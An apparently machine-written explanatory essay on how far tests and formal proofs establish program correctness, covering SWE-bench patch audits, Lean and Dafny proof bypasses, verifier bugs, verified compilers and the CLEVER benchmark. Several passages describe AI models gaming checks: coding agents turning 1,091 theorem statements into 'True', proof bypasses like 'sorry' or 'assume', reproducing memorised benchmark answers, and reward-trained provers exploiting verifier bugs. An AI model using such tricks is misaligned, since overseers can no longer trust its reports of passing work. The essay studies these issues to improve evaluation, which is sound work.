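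The paper gives the difference, 26.8, as a percentage of the passing patches, but it is a percentage of all 500 tasks. The search overturned 134 of 425 passing patches, which is 31.5%, so nearly a third and not a quarter. (The paper isn't entirely consistent about this experiment. An appendix describes it as not yet run, and gives 122 of 421, or 29.0%, for the same search in a related setting. The rough size is safer than the decimals.)

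On 242 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the same kind of search cut the score from 61.2% to 17.4%, overturning more than 70% of the passing patches.

**What a specification adds.** Other runs changed what the agent received or had to write. The formal rows below are averages over the three verifiers. The "plain" specifications are lists of requirements in structured English.

| Specification | Score on hidden tests | Score with stricter check | Stricter check |
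|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 58.2% | Counterexample search |
| Formal, written by the agent | 84.8% | 84.7% | Proof, and judges compare it with the patch |
| Plain, written by the agent | 84.2% | 57.2% | Counterexample search |
| Formal, supplied | 95.1% | 94.2% | Proof, and judges compare it with the patch |
| Plain, supplied | 97.8% | 80.0% | Counterexample search |

A correct formal specification raised the score on hidden tests from 85.0% to 95.1%. Naming only the relevant functions and files raised it to 88.2%, so part of the gain came from learning where to make the change. The other 6.9 points came from the specification and the verifier together.

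Proving probably didn't contribute much of that increase, because the plain specifications raised the test score even further, to 97.8%, without any verifier. Both kinds of specification contain information that the issue may lack. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue proposes capping a threshold at 1, but the hidden test expects infinity, so any specification that matches the test has to include that answer. Ma and colleagues documented such disclosures in 11 to 37 tasks, depending on the verifier. On SWE-bench Pro, agents scored lower with a supplied formal specification (55.8% to 59.9%) than without one (61.2%).

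Ma and colleagues also conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing tests and being correct. Their evidence is that the stricter check lowers the score by less than one point with a supplied formal specification, but by 17.8 points with a plain one. However, the two groups were checked differently. With the plain specifications, an agent searched for counterexamples to the Python patch itself. With the formal ones, the verifier checked the separate version, and three language-model judges decided whether it behaved like the patch. The judges rejected 24 of 4,987 submissions. Either the patches matched almost every time or the judges were too lenient. Running the counterexample search on the formal group's patches would help show which.

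An agent that wrote its own formal specification did no better than one without any. It usually proved that its code met the specification, so the specification was the likely problem. To check this, Ma and colleagues had the model write specifications without a patch and had three language-model auditors judge them. The auditors, which could run programs through the verifier and call the real functions, accepted 46.0% of the specifications for Nagini, 60.0% for Velvet and 61.4% for Lean, an average of 56%.

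The most common fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification left out part of the task. For example, if an issue requires changes to two functions and the specification describes only one, a program can satisfy it and still get the other function wrong. Far fewer specifications were wrong about the functions they covered, with 13.1% too strong and 3.9% too weak.

The auditors also judged specifications from runs in which the agent wrote both a specification and a patch, but they did not see the patch or its test result. They rejected 92% of the specifications as inadequate when the patch failed the tests and 51% when it passed. This difference suggests that the verdicts are informative, although language models can miss the same errors, and Ma and colleagues describe the verdicts as evidence, not proof.

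One result suggests that writing a specification can help. When the agent knew which functions to change, it scored 91.1% under the stricter check while writing its own specifications, compared with 88.2% on the tests alone without them. So the paper's conclusion that self-written specifications don't help may hold only for agents that also have to find those functions.

### Tests that reject correct programs

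A patch that followed the scikit-learn issue and capped the threshold at 1 would fail the hidden test. Tests that reject correct patches make scores too low, and they were one reason OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people on each, to filter out unfair ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

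In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution might not have. For example, the tests for one issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered behaviour outside the task. The developers of SymPy, an algebra library, had fixed three issues at once, and the task description covers only the third. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. By this standard, the SWE-ABS test with a numeric password might also be too wide. Whether the patch or the test is at fault depends on how much one reads into the issue. (Writing a formal specification doesn't remove this difficulty,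 because a reference specification can be too strong as well.)

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.0%, so it must have passed at least seven of them.

When tests require something the task description doesn't mention, a model could pass them by guessing well or by reproducing a memorized answer. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or reference patches. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and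 recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

Frontier models' scores on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its automated pipeline flagged 200 tasks as broken, and its human reviewers found 249, or 34%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro about five months after making it, The Decoder reported.

A test score therefore mixes two errors. Let $c$ be the share of tasks for which the model writes a correct patch, $a$ the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and $b$ the share of wrong patches that they accept. The score is

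$$s = c(1-a) + (1-c)\,b$$

A search for counterexamples among passing patches estimates the second term, which was 26.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8. It can't estimate $a$, because it excludes patches that failed. The remaining 58.2% is an estimate of $c(1-a)$, so if the tests rejected one correct patch in ten, $c$ would be about 65%. If the search missed any wrong patches, $c$ would be lower.

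## What does an accepted proof establish, and what does it leave open?

When a verifier accepts a proof that a program meets its specification, it has checked a theorem of the form

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$$

where $P$ is the precondition, $Q$ the postcondition and $f$ the program. For the corrected `largest`, it covers every non-empty list of integers.

But the $f$ in the theorem is a mathematical function, while the user runs a compiled program on a real machine. The theorem holds for that program only if everything in the *trusted base* is correct: the verifier, the compiler, the runtime (support code that manages memory, reads files and so on), any statements the proof assumes, and the specification.

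The precondition excludes the empty list, so a verified `largest` may crash on one. A less obvious gap is that the compiled program can run out of stack space on a list of many millions of elements, because the recursive Lean version of `largest` calls itself once per element. The proof doesn't rule this out because it is about the mathematical function, which has no stack.

The theorem also assumes that $f(x)$ exists, so the program has to terminate. Lean normally rejects a recursive function unless it is shown to terminate. Dafny does too, but a programmer can waive this requirement by writing `decreases *`. The postcondition then constrains only the runs that finish. A version of `largest` that loops forever would meet its specification in this weaker sense, known as *partial correctness*, because it never returns a wrong answer. *Total correctness* also requires termination, but it doesn't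 limit how long the program takes to finish.

### Blocking proof bypasses

If we put the bypass `assume m in xs;` at the end of the buggy `largest`, Dafny can prove the postcondition, but the function still returns 0 for [-2, -7].

| Verifier | Bypass | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | `sorry` | Stands in for a missing proof |
| Lean | `axiom` | Declares a statement true |
| Lean | `native_decide` | Trusts the result of running compiled code |
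| Lean | `implemented_by`, `extern` | Runs different code from the code in the theorem |
| Dafny | `assume` | Accepts a claim at one point in the program |
| Dafny | `{:axiom}` | Accepts a specification without proof |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | Switches off checking for one definition |
| Dafny | `{:extern}` | Trusts the specification of code written elsewhere |
| Verus | `assume`, `admit` | Accepts one claim, or everything still unproved |
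| Verus | `external_body` | Trusts a function's specification without checking its body |

All of these have legitimate uses. For example, a program that reads a file has to call the operating system, and the proof has to rely on an assumption about what that call does.

The simplest defence against misuse is to search the file for forbidden words. Breen and colleagues do this for the four Dafny bypasses in the table before they run the verifier. They also check that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still there. A model could still pass both checks by redefining a term used in those clauses to be always true, so a second language model looks for such tricks.

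*Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (Zhong and Si, 2025) counts a Verus answer as a success only if the verifier accepts it and it is "intact", meaning that a syntax checker finds the executable code and the specification unchanged.

Lean's `#print axioms` command allows a more thorough check by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. If the theorem or anything it depends on uses `sorry`, the list includes the axiom `sorryAx`. An evaluator can reject any proof that depends on more than Lean's three standard axioms. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of audit on 75,348 declarations and found only those three. The command doesn't reveal uses of `implemented_by` or `extern`, which change the code that runs without changing the theorem.

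An audit of axioms cannot show whether a theorem is worth proving, though. Wang and colleagues were using coding agents to translate a verified C compiler from Rocq, another proof assistant, into Lean. Their first review found that 1,091 theorem statements had become simply `True`, which is trivial to prove, even though the project had built successfully.

### Bugs in the verifier

A bug in the verifier can also make it accept an invalid proof. In the worst case, it accepts a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows, including that the buggy `largest` is correct.

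The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.34.0 describe three ways to prove `False`, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. One used the runtime, which keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object. Forcing the count past its maximum corrupted the object, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of `False`.

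The other two were in the kernel. In one, the result of checking whether two expressions are equal could depend on what the kernel had compared before. In the other, the kernel mishandled a check of whether something is a proposition. An independent kernel called nanoda, written in Rust, also accepted the false proof based on that second mistake. Separately written checkers can share a fault, as the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

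The Lean 4.32.1 release notes recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Six days later, the 4.32.2 notes announced a fix for a kernel bug that a proof could exploit even when checked with comparator. Nanoda, a separate Lean proof checker, didn't have the bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda.

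A fault outside the kernel can cause a proof assistant to accept a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short false proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked because of a flaw in a string function.

The three bugs fixed in version 4.34.0 all need deliberately constructed input, so they are very unlikely to affect an ordinary verified program whose proof was written in good faith. They matter more if the proof comes from a model trained with rewards for accepted proofs, since the model may make a great many attempts and its training rewards any exploit that gets a proof accepted.

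Passing tests becomes weaker evidence as the number of attempts grows, but an accepted proof is as strong on the hundredth attempt as on the first, provided the verifier is sound. If it isn't, each attempt is another chance for an invalid proof to be accepted.

### Testing a verified compiler

A proof about source code doesn't cover the compiler. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. A version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux evaluated `x > y` as true when `x` was 1 and `y` was 255, because it mishandled the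 types of the two variables. `largest` depends on comparisons like this one, so if the compiler gets them wrong, the compiled program can be wrong even when its source code has been proved correct.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that whenever compilation succeeds, the assembly program behaves only in ways the C program allows. The proof assumes that the C program avoids undefined behaviour (operations such as dividing by zero, to which the C standard gives no meaning). Together with a proof about the C program, this gives a guarantee about the assembly code.

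Csmith still found bugs in CompCert. Six were in the front end, which had no proof, and made CompCert produce wrong code. In one, it compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to code that gave 0, though the answer is always 1. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which the proof assumes is correct. The description left out the limit on a 16-bit field, so CompCert generated an instruction containing -44,432, which the assembler rejected because it doesn't fit.

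Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle part, which transforms and optimises the program. They found bugs there in every other compiler they tested, and had designed Csmith mainly to look for them. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find wrong code in the development version, despite about six CPU-years of testing on CompCert. This is good evidence that the proof was effective, because an extensive search found faults only in parts the proof didn't cover or where it relied on an incorrect description.

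Even a verified compiler depends on a lot of software that its proof doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues list what their Lean version of CompCert relies on. The theorem covers only the steps after parsing and before the assembly code becomes a file, so it excludes the parser, assembler and linker. The compiler is a Lean program, so it also depends on Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, and on the ordinary, unverified C compiler that compiles Lean's output.

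### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several servers keep shared data consistent. They read and tested the code, and spent more than eight months looking for faults in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. They found no faults in the protocols but 16 bugs elsewhere.

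Eleven of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, a small amount of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim treated each network read as a client's whole request, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. A single lost packet could hide an update from clients permanently.

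Two bugs were in specifications and three in the verification tools. Two of the tool bugs could make IronFleet's framework report an incorrect program as verified.

The faulty parts typically contained only a few hundred lines of code, so testing them heavily is practical. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

The study also looked at known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found many in the protocols, which suggests that verification helped. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected to this comparison and argued that the useful question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study can't answer that, because the verified systems were research prototypes and nobody spent the same effort on testing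 an unverified rival.

A more recent experiment tested lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean. The agents proved, among other things, that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for any data under one gigabyte. (That theorem alone would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged.) kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when Claude tested the program by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification wouldn't lead Claude to give up.

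In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but two bugs turned up outside it. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorems cover. The reader requests as much memory as the file's header specifies, so a 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes crashes it.

The other was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean at the time. To store an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime requests $24 + n$ bytes of memory. It computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to 0 at $2^{64}$. If $n$ is $2^{64} - 1$, the result is 23, and the program writes past the end of a 23-byte block. No proof about lean-zip could have revealed this, because proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime is correct.

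The fuzzers found no errors in the verified code over 105 million runs, but this is weaker evidence for the proofs than it may seem. The fuzzers mainly looked for memory errors and crashes, and Lean's design rules out most memory errors even in programs with no theorems.

### A narrow theorem about 123 libraries

A proof can cover every input and still establish little about what a program computes. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass generated data to some of a library's functions. The proofs cover 239 of these programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test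 Entry Points* (2026). Each theorem states that on any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a negligible share of them. Such proofs are valuable because memory errors are a major source of security holes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

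Still, the buggy `largest` would pass, because it never crashes on a list of integers and the theorem doesn't cover what it returns. Unless a fuzz test includes an assertion about the answer, a library can satisfy the theorem and compute the wrong answer every time. The method isn't limited to such narrow properties, and OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to its published standard.

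These proofs concern compiled code, so they rely on formal models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux rather than on the compiler being correct. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, whose instruction set is considerably harder to model than RISC-V's. The x86 version of a library is a different compiled program, so a proof about the RISC-V version doesn't directly cover it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. The proof's makers believe it is the first of its kind to be published.

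### Verified programs that fail their tests

Breen and colleagues measured how often verified programs pass ordinary tests. They translated 250 problems (100 easy, 100 medium and 50 hard) into Dafny from LiveCodeBench-Pro, a collection of programming-contest problems. The model receives each problem in English with a formal specification, and must write both the code and the proof. Their system, AxDafny, can revise its answer up to 20 times using Dafny's error messages. It produced verified programs for 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 with one attempt.

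They then compiled the verified programs to Python and ran the contest's original tests, with its limits on time and memory. They report the results for the easy and medium problems:

| Difficulty | Problems | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

Of the 127 verified programs, 38 (30%) passed. The end-to-end rate, which requires both a proof and acceptable speed, is 32% on easy problems and 6% on medium ones, compared with 75% and 52% for verification alone.

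None of the 89 failures was a wrong answer, as we would expect if the specifications were right. However, a program that ran out of time might have given a wrong answer if it had finished.

Breen and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. One is that the specifications generally don't limit running time or memory, so the model can choose an algorithm that is easy to prove correct but slow to run. For example, `largest` could go through the list and return the first element that is at least as large as every element. That is almost a copy of the postcondition, so the proof is easy. But on 200,000 numbers in rising order it makes about 20 billion comparisons, which might take Python a quarter of an hour. The ordinary loop makes 200,000 and finishes in a fraction of a second.

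The other reason is that Dafny's sets and maps can be slow once compiled to Python. Breen and colleagues added a compatibility layer that partly corrects for this, but they don't say how many of the remaining failures come from each cause. A slow algorithm is a flaw in the model's code, while slowness from translation comes from the tools and might disappear with a better compiler. Running the same programs with much longer time limits would help separate the two causes and also show whether the answers were right.

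### Two old objections

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs of programs don't deserve the trust that people give to proofs in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because others read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. A proof that a program is correct is long and dull, so nobody does this with it. The paper also argued that real specifications would be nearly as complicated as the programs, and that each change to a program would require a new proof.

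They were right about readers, since the proofs for the 123 libraries run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET. The reply is that people don't need to read the proofs, because a small program checks them, and people can put that checker through the social process instead. Many people study Lean's kernel, attack it and write rival versions, and each bug they fix makes every later proof more trustworthy. The false proofs of 2026 show that this process is working but unfinished. Language models have also weakened the point about program changes, since a model can write a new proof after each one.

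The checker can't tell whether a specification describes what the user wanted, so people still have to read the specification. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, think that the bottleneck has moved to specifications as proofs have become easier to produce.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, made the more basic objection that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs. He argued that a proof can establish with certainty what an abstract machine does, because the machine's definitions determine its behavior. But a physical computer is a causal system, and only observation can show how it behaves.

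This is true, and it is why the trusted base includes the hardware. But a proof is still evidence about a running program, because it limits what remains to be checked. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold does the same, although no theorem guarantees the strength of the steel. If the verified `largest` function ever returns a wrong maximum for a non-empty list, the fault must be in the trusted base. The results on CompCert and the three distributed systems fit this view better than the idea that proofs offer nothing, since the bugs turned up where the proofs relied on assumptions.

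### Combining proofs with tests

If a proof is evidence that falls short of certainty, how much does it add to a set of passing tests? In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby offered a way to think about this. They call a program *perfect* if it would never fail on any input in its lifetime. A proof can justify a high probability, though not certainty, that a program is perfect.

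They applied this to a system with a backup, such as a complicated controller A and a simple, verified program B, where the system fails only if both do. Suppose A fails on a fraction $p_A$ of inputs, and B has a probability $p_B$ of being imperfect. The chance that both fail on a random input is then at most

$$p_A \times p_B$$

We can't normally multiply two programs' failure rates, because their failures may coincide. Here $p_B$ isn't a failure rate. If B is perfect, it doesn't fail on any input, including the ones that defeat A. If it is imperfect, we assume the worst, namely that it fails whenever A does. (In practice we know neither number exactly, and a doubt that affects both, such as a shared misunderstanding of the requirements, can make the true risk higher than the product of our two best estimates.)

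The same idea works for one program with both a proof and tests. Let $\theta$ be the probability, before testing, that the program is perfect. If it isn't, let $p$ be the fraction of inputs on which it fails. After $N$ random tests without a failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it fails on the next input:

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,p\,(1-p)^N}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^N} \;<\; \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1}{eN}$$

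The bound on the right holds for every $p$ because the denominator on the left is at least $\theta$ and $p(1-p)^N$ is less than $1/(eN)$. A very faulty program would almost certainly have failed a test already, and a slightly faulty one will rarely fail on the next input, so the worst case lies in between, at $p = 1/(N+1)$.

For example, suppose a proof makes us 90% confident that a program is perfect, and the program then passes 1,000 random tests. The probability that it fails on the next input is less than $0.1/0.9 \times 1/2718$, or about 1 in 24,000. If the proof had made us 99% confident, this bound would be about 1 in 269,000. At 90% confidence, reaching that bound would take 11,000 tests.

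The benefit is larger over long periods. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has no chance of being perfect, a year without failures gives only an even chance of another such year. A 90% chance of perfection means at least a 90% chance that the program will never fail, however long people use it. Tests alone can't give that kind of assurance, but a single genuine failure during testing reduces the probability of perfection to zero.

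Finding a value for $\theta$ is difficult. It has to cover the whole trusted base, so it can't be higher than our confidence in the specification, however good the proof is. It also depends on what we count as the program and what we count as a failure. All three distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied had bugs, so none was perfect as a complete system, but their protocols had no known faults. If a slow answer counts as a failure, as it does in a programming contest, at least 89 of AxDafny's 127 verified programs on easy and medium problems were imperfect.

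## What happens to scores when tests no longer count?

CLEVER uses nearly the same problems as HumanEval, but it gives no credit for passing tests. A model solves a problem only if Lean accepts two proofs. When Amitayush Thakur and colleagues presented the benchmark at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, none of the systems they had tried solved more than 1 of its 161 problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) got newer models to solve up to 59.

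Thakur and colleagues left out 3 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Two rely on flexible Python types that Lean can't represent faithfully. The third asks for an MD5 checksum, whose specification would have to spell out the exact computation. Annotators wrote the specifications for the other 161 by hand, which took an average of 25 minutes per problem, plus 15 minutes to review each other's work.

### The four steps

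The model starts from a description in English and has to produce, in order:

1. a Lean specification $\psi$
2. a proof that $\psi$ is equivalent to the reference specification $\psi^*$
3. a Lean program
4. a proof that the program satisfies $\psi^*$

For step 2, the model has to prove this theorem:

$$\forall f:\; \big(\forall x:\; \psi^*(f, x)\big) \Leftrightarrow \big(\forall x:\; \psi(f, x)\big)$$

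Here $f$ stands for any function of the right type, and $\psi(f, x)$ means that $f$ behaves as $\psi$ requires on the input $x$. So two specifications are equivalent if the same programs satisfy both. If even one program satisfies the model's specification but not the reference, or the reverse, the theorem is false and the model fails the problem.

The reference that Thakur and colleagues call hidden is hidden only during step 1, because the model has to see it afterwards to prove anything about it.

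Step 4 uses the reference specification rather than the model's own, so a model that misreads the description in step 1 can still get credit for its program. If step 2 succeeded, the choice makes no difference, because the same programs satisfy both specifications.

### Adding two integers

Every end-to-end success on the authors' *CLEVER Leaderboard* is on problem 53, whose full description is "Add two numbers x and y". This is the reference:

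```
def problem_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) :=
  let spec (res : Int) := res - x - y = 0
  ∃ result, impl x y = result ∧ spec result
```

The name `impl` stands for the program. The second line gives the condition on its result, and the third line requires the program to return a result that meets the condition. (A comment in the dataset labels the first half of the third line "program terminates". That half is true of every Lean function, so it adds nothing. Lean checks termination when it accepts the program.)

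For step 1, the model in the paper's example wrote the more obvious specification `impl x y = x + y`.

Step 2 has two directions. If $f(x, y) - x - y = 0$ for all $x$ and $y$, adding $x + y$ to both sides gives $f(x, y) = x + y$. Lean's `linarith` tactic, which handles linear arithmetic, does this automatically. In the other direction, replacing $f(x, y)$ with $x + y$ turns the left side of the reference into $x + y - x - y$, which is 0.

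The program in step 3 is `x + y`. Step 4 reduces to the same fact, $x + y - x - y = 0$, which Lean's simplifier proves.

The *CLEVER* dataset also contains two tests for this problem, 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 7 = 12. A program that returned $|x| + |y|$ would pass both tests but fail step 4. For $x = -1$ and $y = 1$ it would return 2, and $2 - (-1) - 1$ is 2 instead of 0.

### References that give away the code

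The reference for problem 53 uses subtraction because one containing `x + y` would have given away the program. References for less trivial functions can also give away the program. Suppose a reference for the Fibonacci numbers requires the result to be 0 for $n = 0$, 1 for $n = 1$, and otherwise the sum of the program's results for the two previous numbers. A model can copy those three cases into its program, and the proof then takes little more than expanding definitions.

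Thakur and colleagues show this with problem 72, which asks whether a list is a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards) with a sum of at most $w$. They gave GPT-4o a reference that required the result to be true exactly when "palindrome and sum at most $w$" holds. GPT-4o used that expression as its program, and a few lines of simplification proved the program correct.

They therefore wrote CLEVER's references to be *non-computable*, meaning that a reference states a condition but Lean can't evaluate it by running it. For the Fibonacci numbers, the reference defines a relation between $n$ and its Fibonacci number with three rules:

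- 0 goes with 0.
- 1 goes with 1.
- If $a$ goes with $n$ and $b$ goes with $n + 1$, then $a + b$ goes with $n + 2$.

Lean can't run a relation, so the model has to write a program and then prove that the relation holds between each input and its output. The third rule still contains the recurrence, but the model can't copy that rule into a program and get the proof with almost no extra work.

Some reference specifications in the *CLEVER* dataset define the correct result using an executable helper function. Problem 48 asks whether a string is a palindrome, and its specification requires the result to be true exactly when `is_palindrome`, a helper that comes with the problem, returns true. A model could write a program that just calls this helper, and the proof would be nearly immediate. Similarly, the specification for differentiating a polynomial compares the result with the output of the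 helper `check_derivative`.

Rewriting a reference to hide the code can also introduce mistakes. The non-computable version of problem 72 that Thakur and colleagues print has four conditions:

- If the result is true, the list is a palindrome.
- If the result is true, the sum is at most $w$.
- If the list is not a palindrome, the result is false.
- If the sum is more than $w$, the result is false.

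The last two conditions are logically equivalent to the first two, and none of the four requires the result to be true. This reference is therefore too weak, because a function that always returns false satisfies it. A single test, such as the list [3] with $w = 5$, where the answer should be true, would expose such a function.

Thakur and colleagues had criticised FVAPPS, an earlier Lean benchmark, for this kind of fault. One of its problems asks for the minimum cost of winning an election, and a program that always returns 0 satisfies every theorem the benchmark requires.

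### Ten minutes per problem

Thakur and colleagues measured success with *pass@k-seconds*, the share of problems a system solves within $k$ seconds, and set $k$ to 600. The $k$ in pass@k instead limits the number of attempts. At each step, the model tries again until Lean accepts its output or the time runs out, and the next step gets whatever time is left.

The time limit is meant to make the comparison fair between systems that differ in size and speed, but it also means that the same model gets more attempts on a faster server.

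Retrying has limited benefit because, in the paper's pseudocode, the model can't replace a specification once it compiles. If that specification describes the wrong task, the model spends the rest of its ten minutes looking for a proof that doesn't exist. The same thing happens in step 4 if a wrong program gets through step 3.

The pseudocode also ends the run if time runs out during step 2. Yet one system proved its specification equivalent to the reference on only 2 problems and proved programs correct on 14, so Thakur and colleagues presumably ran the two halves separately.

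They tested two kinds of system. The *few-shot* systems give the model one or two worked examples, and it then writes each specification, program or proof in one go. The others use COPRA, a proof-search agent from some of the same researchers, for steps 2 and 4. COPRA gives the model the remaining goals, the steps so far, the failed steps and Lean's latest error message, and prompts it for one tactic at a time. The specifications and programs still come from few-shot prompting.

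### Why tests don't count

Thakur and colleagues exclude tests from *CLEVER*'s success criterion because tests cover only some inputs and can't guarantee that a program is correct. They describe their goal in the documentation as moving "beyond test-case-driven evaluation".

One problem in their dataset asks for the rolling maximum of a list, which is the largest element so far at each position. The sample program starts its running maximum at 0, which is the same bug as in `largest`. It passes the problem's only test, the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 2], but on [-2, -7] it returns [0, 0] instead of [-2, -2].

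The reference requires every element of the result to come from the part of the list read so far, so this program does not satisfy it. If passing the test were enough, the program would count as a success.

### The results in 2025

The table gives the results from *CLEVER* as counts out of 161 problems. A specification is "proved" if Lean accepted the proof that it is equivalent to the reference.

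| System | Specifications compiled | Specifications proved | Programs compiled | Programs proved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 136 | 1 | 110 | 1 | 0 |
| o4-mini, few-shot | 133 | 2 | 134 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7, few-shot | 140 | 1 | 105 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, few-shot | 115 | 1 | 98 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4o with COPRA | 123 | 3 | 110 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 with COPRA | 131 | 2 | 105 | 14 | 1 |

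o4-mini's score in a single experiment depends heavily on the measure. Its programs compiled on 83% of the problems, it proved its programs correct on 1.9%, and it solved 0.6% from start to finish.

Which system looks best also depends on the column. Although o4-mini compiled by far the most programs (134), Claude 3.7 with COPRA proved the most correct (14) after compiling 29 fewer. DeepSeek-R1 compiled the fewest specifications and the fewest programs, but it proved the most programs correct among the few-shot systems. The end-to-end column barely separates the systems, since five of the six solved the same single problem and the sixth solved none.

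The authors later added two systems to the *CLEVER Leaderboard*. An open model, GPT OSS 20b, used COPRA to prove 8 programs correct and also solved problem 53. The other paired GPT-5 mini for writing code with Kimina Prover, a model specialised in proofs. It proved one program correct and no specification equivalent, so it solved nothing end to end. (The leaderboard has two slips that could mislead a reader. It lists o4-mini as "GPT-4o mini", which is a different model, and it gives the maximum number of proofs as 282 when two proofs for each of 161 problems make 322.)

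The end-to-end count can't exceed the smaller of the two "proved" counts, so no system could have solved more than 3 problems, however many programs it proved correct. Thakur and colleagues attribute the low end-to-end rate largely to the fact that the two halves tend to be easy on different problems.

The proofs that the systems found were short. The longest proof of a program had 35 lines and was for a function that multiplies together all the factorials from $n!$ down to $1!$. The researchers' handwritten correctness proofs for a small random sample of the problems ranged from 10 to 225 lines. Claude 3.7 with COPRA proved a program correct on every problem where any of the other systems did, so all six together succeeded on only 14 of the 161 problems.

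The ten-minute limit may have lowered some of the counts. Claude 3.7's three few-shot proofs of programs took 414 seconds on average, more than two thirds of the limit, so it might have found more proofs with an hour.

### What "compiled" means

It is unclear how many of o4-mini's 134 compiled programs also passed tests, because Thakur and colleagues define "compiled" in two incompatible ways. In the paper's text, they write that a program had to type-check and pass example tests adapted from HumanEval's prompts. In the caption of the results table and on the leaderboard, "compiled" means only that the code is syntactically valid and type-checks.

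The 83% is either a test pass rate, as the text says, or a compilation rate, as the caption says, and the paper doesn't report the other rate separately. If the text is right, 134 programs passed their example tests, and 131 of those had no proof. If the programs only compiled, that is almost no evidence that they work.

There is some evidence for the first reading. When Sosso and colleagues ran the benchmark's software in 2026, a faulty test kept it from accepting a correct solution. So the version they used ran at least some tests, and failing one could block a program that had a valid proof, though the software may have worked differently in 2025.

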